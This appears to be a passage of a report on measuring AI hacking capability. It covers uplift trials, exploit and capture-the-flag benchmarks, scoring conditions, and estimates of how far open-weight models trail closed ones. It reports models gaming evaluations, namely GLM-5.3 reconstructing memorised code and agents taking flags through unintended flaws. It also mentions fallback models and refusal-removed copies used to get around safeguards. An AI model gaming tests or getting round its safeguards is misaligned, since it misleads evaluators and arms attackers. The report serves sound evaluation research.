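The follow-up used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also had no human participants, so it does not show how many novices could have installed the agent and used it well. Sperisen and colleagues think installation is still intimidating for some people but is quickly getting easier, partly because a chatbot can help with it. Users also have fewer chances to do worse than the model when it works as an agent, so the gap that Zhang and colleagues found may shrink as people move from chatbots to agents.

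### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested represented the state of AI in April 2026, a month before RAND published its trial. Readers who saw only the trial's main finding in May would have underestimated what publicly available AI could already do. RAND's estimate is still valid for 2025 chatbots used by those participants, but few release decisions still depend on it.

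Fixing the model version makes a trial's result more likely to be out of date, because the trial ends with the model it started with. Letting the model change keeps the trial closer to real use, but the result becomes an average over several models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, observed after a biology trial that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It proposed running them separately from releases, ideally every six months, to check whether faster tests such as benchmarks predict what people can do. This seems a better use of trials than deciding whether a particular model can be released. Even a six-month cycle is slow, though, because open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months.

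Users' skill with AI changes over time, as do the models. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete novice to AI would get little uplift at first, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. A trial measures current performance, but a developer deciding about a release needs to know how well users would perform later.

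### Participants and real attackers

Researchers can't recruit a representative sample of criminals, so they study students, professionals and other volunteers. These volunteers differ from criminals in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They can practise an attack without fear of arrest, but a criminal may have months to spend and can buy tools or ask accomplices for help. Criminals can also switch to an easier target, while volunteers have to keep working on the challenge they were given.

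The choice of tasks matters too. A practitioner working on a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that the team's biggest worries included how realistic the lab environments were, since uplift on an unrealistic task would mean little. Another practitioner pointed out that a trial must limit the routes an attacker can take, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. RAND's challenges also had no defenders to detect and respond to intruders. Sperisen and colleagues now recommend adding them, although this makes a test much more expensive and means its result depends on how good the defenders are.

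### The missing open-weight arm

RAND's 18-point estimate measures uplift over no AI, so it does not show how much a frontier model would have helped novices who already had an open-weight agent. That gain could have been close to 18 points if the open models of the time were of little use, or close to zero if they were nearly as good as the frontier model.

No public cyber trial appears to have compared participants using an open-weight agent with participants using a frontier model. Meta's study tested an open-weight model against a baseline of search engines, and Che and colleagues also used the internet as their baseline. We cannot estimate what frontier models add by subtracting Meta's result from RAND's, because the two studies had different participants, tasks and time limits, and AI had progressed for more than a year between them.

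The follow-up with Claude Code suggests that including the missing open-weight arm could considerably change the measured uplift. A trial that repeated RAND's challenges today, with a current agent in one arm and no AI in the other, would probably find a very large uplift. But AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks, so an open-weight agent might solve many of the same challenges, and the uplift over that baseline could be small. This is an inference from separate tests, and a trial with three arms (no AI, an open-weight agent and a frontier agent) could check it.

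Such a trial would have to be large, because the difference between two good agents is likely to be smaller than that between an agent and no agent. In the invented example, the frontier model's uplift over the best open-weight agent was 15 points (45 per cent against 30). Detecting it with 80 per cent probability would take about 160 people per arm, or nearly 500 in all, three times as many as RAND had. After a stronger open-weight agent raised the 30 per cent to 42, detecting the remaining 3 points would take more than 4,000 people per arm.

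Researchers could reduce these numbers by having each person use both agents on different tasks, in random order, so that differences in skill between people matter less. But participants would carry what they learned with the first agent over to the second. The open-weight baseline would also keep improving during recruitment, and Paskov and colleagues report that improvements in open models make incremental gains harder to detect.

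## Capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid the cost of recruiting thousands of people, because an agent attempts the tasks alone. They also let an evaluator give a frontier model and an open-weight one the same tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of one full run of its 1,507 tasks at about $3,000. Much of the public evidence on how far open-weight models trail therefore consists of benchmark scores. But the same model can get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on what the evaluator tells it, how many attempts count and what is accepted as proof of success.

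### A CyberGym run from start to finish

Each CyberGym task uses a real vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, found in an open-source program and that the developers later fixed. The agent gets the program's source code from before the fix (a median of about 387,000 lines) and a description of the vulnerability's approximate location and cause, typically about 24 words long. It works in a container, an isolated software environment, and must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability.

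The agent usually begins by searching the code for whatever the description mentions. It drafts and submits an input, and the environment runs the program on it and returns the output. If nothing happens, the agent revises the input and tries again. Wang, Shi and colleagues stopped the agent after 100 steps, and in one comparison set limits that came to about $2 per task. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, according to earlier research they cite.

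The program contains sanitizers, which are checks that crash it when it mishandles memory. An input counts as a success only if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it. Otherwise an agent could get credit for triggering some other vulnerability. The score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds. In the first full runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, at 17.9 per cent.

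CyberGym measures whether an agent can reproduce a vulnerability that somebody else has already reported. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 presents it as a test of vulnerability discovery, but the agent gets a description of what to look for. Reproducing the vulnerability also falls short of a working exploit, because a crash alone doesn't give an attacker control over the program.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

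CyberGym scores are usually pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves with one attempt at each. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 0.2) has a 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67 per cent chance of solving it within five attempts (k = 5), and a 93 per cent chance within 12. Evaluators use different values of k, so it makes little sense to compare their percentages directly. Epoch AI notes that AISI reports pass@1 on its hacking puzzles, while OpenAI reports pass@12 on another set. Anthropic used pass@8 for a benchmark of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency.

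The formula gives too high a figure when some tasks are much harder than others, because attempts at the same task then tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent's pass@1 is 20 per cent because it always solves one task in five and never solves the rest. Its pass@5 is also 20 per cent, since more attempts don't help. If it instead solves half of the tasks 40 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, its pass@1 is still 20 per cent, but its pass@5 is 46 per cent. Putting the average success rate into the formula gives 67 per cent in both cases. Attempts also stop being independent if the agent carries notes from one to the next, but then retrying may help more than the formula predicts.

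Real results show the same problem. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of them at least once, typically succeeding in two of the three attempts on each of those 18. Its success rate per attempt was therefore roughly 29 per cent across all 41. At that rate, the formula would predict about 26 vulnerabilities exploited within three attempts, rather than 18. Most of the other 23 were probably too hard for the model within its budget, so a few more attempts might not have changed much.

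Pass@k is the more relevant measure when attackers can test exploits privately on a copy of the software, because they can retry as often as their budget allows, which favours cheap open-weight agents. If the first failure would alert the defenders, pass@1 is more relevant.

### What the main benchmarks measure

The older benchmarks use puzzles from hacking contests. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, an agent must break a system's security to get a hidden string of text, the flag, so a correct flag proves success. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, and NYU CTF has 200. InterCode-CTF is a similar suite. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that contest puzzles are too idealised to capture much of the complexity of real software.

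AISI sorts its own CTFs into four skill tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Epoch AI treats each tier as a separate benchmark. This gives a rough idea of whose work a model could do and prevents many easy tasks from hiding differences on the hard ones.

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, each testing whether an agent can exploit a web application with a known vulnerability. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to files. OpenAI runs 34 of these tasks without giving the agent the source code or a description of the vulnerability, so the agent starts with about as much information as an outside attacker would.

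*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent a vulnerability, an input that already triggers it, and two hours to build an exploit that runs the agent's own code. Of the 898 vulnerabilities, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent proves that its exploit worked by retrieving a hidden flag, and an AI judge then checks whether it used the intended vulnerability. In the results published in May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, and GLM-5.1, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on four.

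ExploitBench instead records how far an agent gets up a ladder of 16 steps in five tiers. The tiers, from lowest to highest, are reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control inside the JavaScript engine, gaining control beyond the engine's protective boundary, and taking over the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. Automatic checks verify each step, so scoring needs no AI judge. An attempt ends after 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The 41 vulnerabilities in the UK and US test of Kimi K3 come from this benchmark.

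A ladder reveals differences that a pass-or-fail score would hide. In Lee and Brumley's main test, none of the eight publicly available models reached the top step, so all would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail benchmark. On the ladder, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine for 13 vulnerabilities, GLM-5.1 for three and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 for none. However, an average ladder score is hard to interpret, because 50 per cent could come from an agent that fully exploits half of the vulnerabilities or from one that gets halfway on all of them. The second agent would be little use to a beginner, although, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues point out, a sophisticated attacker could complete a partial exploit.

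### How test conditions change scores

The information an agent receives can matter as much as the choice of model. CyberGym has four levels. At Level 0 the agent gets only the source code, and at Level 1, the usual setting, it also gets a description of the vulnerability. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and Level 3 adds the fix itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran the same GPT-4.1 agent at each level, and its success rate rose from 3.5 per cent at Level 0 to 9.4 per cent at Level 1, 13.1 per cent at Level 2 and 17.1 per cent at Level 3. Even Level 3 is realistic for some attacks, since attackers routinely study published fixes to break into systems that don't have them yet. ExploitBench also provides the fix.

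Reasoning effort had a similar effect. On a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning and 22 per cent with high reasoning.

Time limits affect some models more than others. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview kept solving new ones well beyond two hours. A short limit therefore makes the gap between them look smaller. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of hours because a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow on the day of the test.

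Lee and Brumley repeated their test with automatic reminders during the run, such as to submit partial work or not to give up early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine for 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because connection failures ended more of its attempts.

ExploitGym's main results are for programs with standard security defences switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GLM-5.1's from four to zero. Mythos Preview solved about 30 per cent more tasks than GPT-5.5 without the defences and more than twice as many with them. Attackers usually face at least some of these defences, so the main results probably overstate how often the exploits would work in practice and may understate the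 strongest model's advantage.

Scores also depend on what counts as success, because agents often captured ExploitGym's flag through a vulnerability other than the intended one. If every captured flag counts, Mythos Preview has 226 successes, GPT-5.5 has 210 and GLM-5.1 has 11, so the two closed models are almost level. Counting only flags captured through the intended vulnerability is better for judging how serious that vulnerability is. But attackers rarely care which vulnerability they use, so counting every flag seems more relevant to uplift.

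The ExploitGym scores measure capability with the developers' safety filters off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88 per cent of attempts before the agent used any tools. In the remaining attempts, the agent made no progress towards an exploit. Some models also refused tasks without any filter. GLM-5.1 declined 23 tasks, so its score may understate what a copy modified to remove refusals could do.

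### Developer-reported and leaderboard scores

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 per cent on CyberGym. According to the model card, the model made one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, at maximum reasoning effort and with no time limit. Z.ai also deleted the programs' version histories and blocked most of the internet so that the agent could not look up the answers. The lack of a time limit probably raised the score compared with the original 100-step limit, while the precautions against cheating may have lowered it compared with tests without them.

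Blanco observed that GLM-5.3 was not on the benchmark maintainers' public leaderboard on 18 August 2026, four days after Z.ai announced the model. GLM-5.1 was listed at 68.7 per cent, but Z.ai had submitted that result itself under its other name, Zhipu AI, so a leaderboard entry is not necessarily an independent test. For both kinds of score, it is worth checking who ran the model and under what conditions.

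Developers may also change the set of tasks. Z.ai's ExploitGym results cover 869 of the 898 tasks, and it adjusted the time limit for each model's usual speed. These changes may be sensible, but they make its results harder to compare with those in the original paper.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. Several CTF suites are now saturated. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists Mythos Preview at 100 per cent on Cybench, and Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, at 100 per cent on InterCode-CTF.

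CyberGym went from hard to nearly saturated in less than a year. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90 per cent, according to the security company depthfirst in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Depthfirst considers Level 1 saturated and wants the industry to move on to harder tests.

The highest achievable score can be well below 100 per cent because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5 per cent of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague, and suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95 per cent. The instructions don't make it very clear that only the described vulnerability counts, and frontier models cause some kind of crash more than 95 per cent of the time. depthfirst also found tasks in which the description, the fix and the reference answer did not match. It warns that the difference between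 scores of 90 and 95 per cent may mostly reflect how well a developer has adapted its system to the benchmark.

Once two models can solve nearly every solvable task, they get similar scores even if one is much stronger, just as a school arithmetic test can't distinguish a good pupil from a mathematician. This makes open and closed models look equal in the results in Z.ai's model card. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are both closed models.

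| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, tasks solved | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average ladder score | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3, the open-weight model, leads by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. On ExploitGym, it solves about half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol in two hours, and the gap is wider after six. Using CyberGym alone could therefore hide what the closed models add for an attacker who can download GLM-5.3. Z.ai marks the Fable 5 results "w/ fallback", which probably means that another model handled requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. If so, the table may understate Fable 5's capabilities.

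ExploitGym still separates models, but may not for long. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, up from 32.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026). The maximum score is below 100 per cent because some of the vulnerabilities don't allow an attacker to run code. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 60 to 70 per cent do. If the ceiling is 65 per cent, GPT-6 Cyber would already have solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks.

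### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model whose training data included the tasks or their solutions. The model may partly remember the answers, so its score would overstate how well it would do on new software. Benchmarks based on real vulnerabilities are especially prone to contamination because the reports and fixes are usually public.

Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9 per cent of the older ones and 12.5 per cent of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7 per cent of the older ones and 5.6 per cent of the newer ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 142 newer vulnerabilities, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It would be hard to repeat today, since all of CyberGym's vulnerabilities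 date from April 2025 or earlier and the training data of most current models probably extends beyond that.

Contamination can distort comparisons between open and closed models if it affects one more than the other. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software-engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself. Contamination is only one possible explanation, because the tasks also differed, and CAISI's benchmark did not cover hacking. Still, the discrepancy suggests caution when an open-weight model appears to match closed models on public tests.

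Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such training can build real skill, but if the tasks closely resemble a benchmark's, it can raise the benchmark score more than it improves the model's general ability.

Keeping tasks secret reduces both problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults. ExploitGym uses public tasks but considers contamination less of a concern because complete exploits for most of them are not widely available. Its AI judge is also supposed to reject an agent that merely reproduces a public exploit.

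### What the benchmarks leave out

Nobody defends the target in these benchmarks. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article about 466 matches between agents, points out that the scores above 80 per cent on NYU CTF, Cybench and CyberGym come almost entirely from agents working alone. A real defender might notice a failed attempt and block the next one. Benchmark agents don't face that risk, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could avoid detection.

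The evaluator also chooses the target and, in ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the vulnerability, whereas a criminal has to decide which organisation is worth attacking and which of its systems to try first. Cyber ranges cover more of this work, but the evaluator still chooses the network.

Vulnerability discovery in large codebases is another gap in the benchmarks. In June 2026 Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark that measures how well models find vulnerabilities in source code, and thought a private Anthropic benchmark might come closest. CyberGym's Level 0 tests discovery, but developers mostly publish Level 1 results.

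The best public candidate since then is the successor benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It has 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects, and the agent must find a vulnerability, prove it with a working input and write a fix. This comes much closer to what Epoch AI found missing, but how well the benchmark separates the strongest models of late 2026 is not yet clear. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) also tests finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but its scores are already close together. In November a model called Wonder led with 80.4 per cent, while Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5 per cent and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 75.2 per cent.

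There is now an unsaturated discovery benchmark for web applications. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives agents 100 private web applications and programming interfaces, with no source code or hints. On 25 November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 21, and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved none. Saturation can't explain the near tie at the top, so open-weight models may be close to closed ones at this kind of work. But BB Arena excludes a model from its ranking if safety refusals stopped it in more than ten tasks, so stronger closed models may be missing. Attacking web applications from the outside is also a different skill from searching a large codebase.

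Discovery is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in a large program, so an agent that finds a real but unlisted one may get no credit. Evaluators can instead run agents on current software and count the new vulnerabilities they find, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did across 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities, while GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven. But developers then fix what the agents found, so a later model faces a different and probably harder test.

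Checking the findings also takes a lot of human work. During the main CyberGym experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed even the fixed versions of programs. Only 35 of these still crashed the latest versions, and manual analysis reduced them to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. A benchmark that counted only the vulnerabilities found would not measure this work, so it would also miss one of the main advantages Epoch AI saw in Mythos Preview, its lower rate of false alarms.

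## How many months open-weight models trail

A difference in benchmark scores is hard to interpret on its own. Ten percentage points may separate two models released a month apart on one benchmark and a year apart on another. Evaluators therefore often convert scores into a lag, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's performance. For the open-weight models of 2026, most estimates are between four and eight months. A developer can use the lag to estimate how much time defenders would gain if it held back a new model. The lag is less useful for estimating uplift, because a model four months behind can be nearly as good as the best closed model or much worse, depending on how fast closed models improved in those four months.

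### Finding the matching model

Evaluators measure the lag by giving the same tests to a new open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They then find the closed model that scored about the same and count the months between the two releases.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, applies a stricter version of this method. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and records the first closed model and the first open one to cross each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, 4.3 months later. The method works only if the benchmark tested the first models able to cross each threshold. If it missed the first open one, the measured lag is too long. The first model to cross is also often one that scored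 unusually well by chance, which gives closed models an advantage on benchmarks that test more of them.

Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, though none of the 17 benchmarks is a dedicated security test. The post suggests that developers of open models train on benchmark material or tune their models to the tests, so public hacking tasks could also understate the lag. The private figure may be somewhat too long, because testers who want to keep their tasks secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which slightly degrade the models' performance.

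### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's first public analysis of the cyber lag covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were then the main candidates for the strongest open-weight model at hacking. AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared average success rates.

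GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The mix of tasks could have made the open models look better than they are. AISI rates 43 of the 70 tasks as suitable for technical non-experts or for apprentices with up to about three years' experience, and only eight as needing an expert with ten years or more, so a model could get a respectable average without being able to do the hardest tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the two closed models at all four levels of difficulty, which makes this less of a concern, though eight expert tasks is a small sample. When AISI repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task,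 the open models matched the same closed models as before, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the lower token limit.

AISI also tested the models on its cyber ranges, where each step of the attack makes the next one possible. Unlike a set of separate puzzles, the ranges test whether an agent can keep a long operation going. The published results are for The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

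GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. AISI summarises its findings as a lag of four to seven months, but on this range DeepSeek V4-Pro was evidently more than seven months behind.

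The attack is easier for every model because there are no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but this may help some models more than others. An agent that makes many clumsy attempts before each success can complete as many steps as one that usually succeeds the first time, but a watchful defender would hinder the clumsy agent more.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warned that the results did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

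### Kimi K3

The next open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not repeat that jump. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and compared it with the most cyber-capable US models, whose outer safeguards they had switched off. The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
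|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but was far behind the leading closed models. It completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. That success also raised Kimi K3's average. If one run reached step 32 and the average was 17, the other nine averaged about step 15. An attacker who can make ten attempts might care more about the one success than about the average.

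UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and did not express the difference in months. They ran only a few tests because of how the model was hosted.

Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of challenges. The model did well on self-contained technical tasks, including cryptographic attacks and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen produce a verified solution on CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks with several dependent stages. It solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets.

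CyScenarioBench allows a rough estimate of the lag. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it, and closed models began solving scenarios early in 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular traces the closed models' progress on such attacks back to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first to solve a scenario, Kimi K3 reached the same threshold about seven months later. Solving one scenario is a low threshold, though, and Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable and efficient in longer operations.

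### Combining many benchmarks

A lag based on one test may reflect the peculiarities of that test. CAISI therefore combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

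A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models even if they have not all taken the same tests. It then expresses ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, CAISI scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4-Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4-Pro should solve it about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

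Cyber is only one of five equally weighted subjects in that estimate, alongside software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The eight-month lag therefore doesn't contradict the five months that AISI measured on narrow cyber tasks. On the evaluation's cyber benchmark of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored an estimated 32 per cent, based on a subset of the challenges.

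The measured lag can change by several months depending on the benchmarks used. In DeepSeek's own reported results, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad. Two of the benchmarks also used non-public tasks.

By CAISI's estimates, GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in overall ability. On cyber benchmarks alone, its closest match was Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of four months, the same as on AISI's narrow tasks. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

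Epoch AI's figures show the opposite pattern. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its ability. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark with a steep curve, because a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, while a benchmark with a shallower curve can distinguish models over a wider range. Combining benchmarks allows comparisons over periods in which any single one would have saturated.

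The Cyber ECI is a version of this index that Epoch AI built from the security benchmarks it used to assess Mythos Preview. An open model's lag is measured from when the best closed models first reached its score. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its research on the subject, dates this estimate to 16 October 2026. Epoch AI found that the lag on the general index has averaged only four months since January.

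Open models may trail further in hacking than in other subjects if they are trained on the outputs of closed models, a practice known as distillation. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 this way on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would contain few examples of them. That would fit Kimi K3's poor exploit results, but the accusation is unproven. GLM-5.2 trails less in hacking than it does overall, which suggests that any such effect isn't general. Developers can also train a model directly on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

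### Government and company tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports the US estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes the GLM-5.3 results, which the institute published on 30 October. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 of 16 points on ExploitBench, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It reached the highest tier on eight of the 41 vulnerabilities, compared with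 one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing.

In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, well below its predecessor, because on 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted anything to the scoring tool. The institute then changed several scaffold settings at once and retested both GLM models. Calculating the lag from the first run would have made Z.ai's newer model appear further behind than its older one.

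The corrected results still call for some caution because the exploits ran against Chrome's JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute also could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its solutions during the test or learned them from public material in training.

Irregular found direct signs of memorisation in another test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find vulnerabilities that the evaluators had added to open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the recalled code only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation does not necessarily make the lag look shorter, though it would if open models relied on it more.

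On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 solved three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

### Why the estimates differ

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | 5 |
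| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's five subjects | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber benchmarks | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were both further behind on the range than on narrow tasks, so a combined estimate depends on how much weight each gets. Pooling the results into one ability score has the same problem. In tests by CAISI, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges by 70.5 per cent to 65.6 per cent, but lost on ExploitBench by 40.7 per cent to 57.2 per cent, so a different mix of tests could reverse their order.

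A score from a single benchmark is even less certain. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber scale using only ExploitBench, so its position has a wider margin of error than those of the other models, which were tested on more benchmarks. A model's score can also vary between tests on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 has scored 17.5, 21.0, 21.4 and 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench in tests by the Japanese, American and British institutes. These differences are small compared with the gap to the leading US models, but they could easily change which older closed model appears to be the closest match.

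Token limits are difficult to compare. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks. CAISI allowed one million on its capture-the-flag challenges, but these were "weighted" tokens, so most of the text a model read counted for much less than the text it wrote. As with the time limits on ExploitGym, a low limit can make the lag look shorter by stopping the stronger model early, or longer by stopping an open model that is slower but would eventually have succeeded.

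CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the US models but left every model's own refusal training in place, including GLM-5.2's. The practical lag is probably shorter than these estimates for attackers who can use the closed models only with the outer safeguards on, and it may be zero for some tasks.

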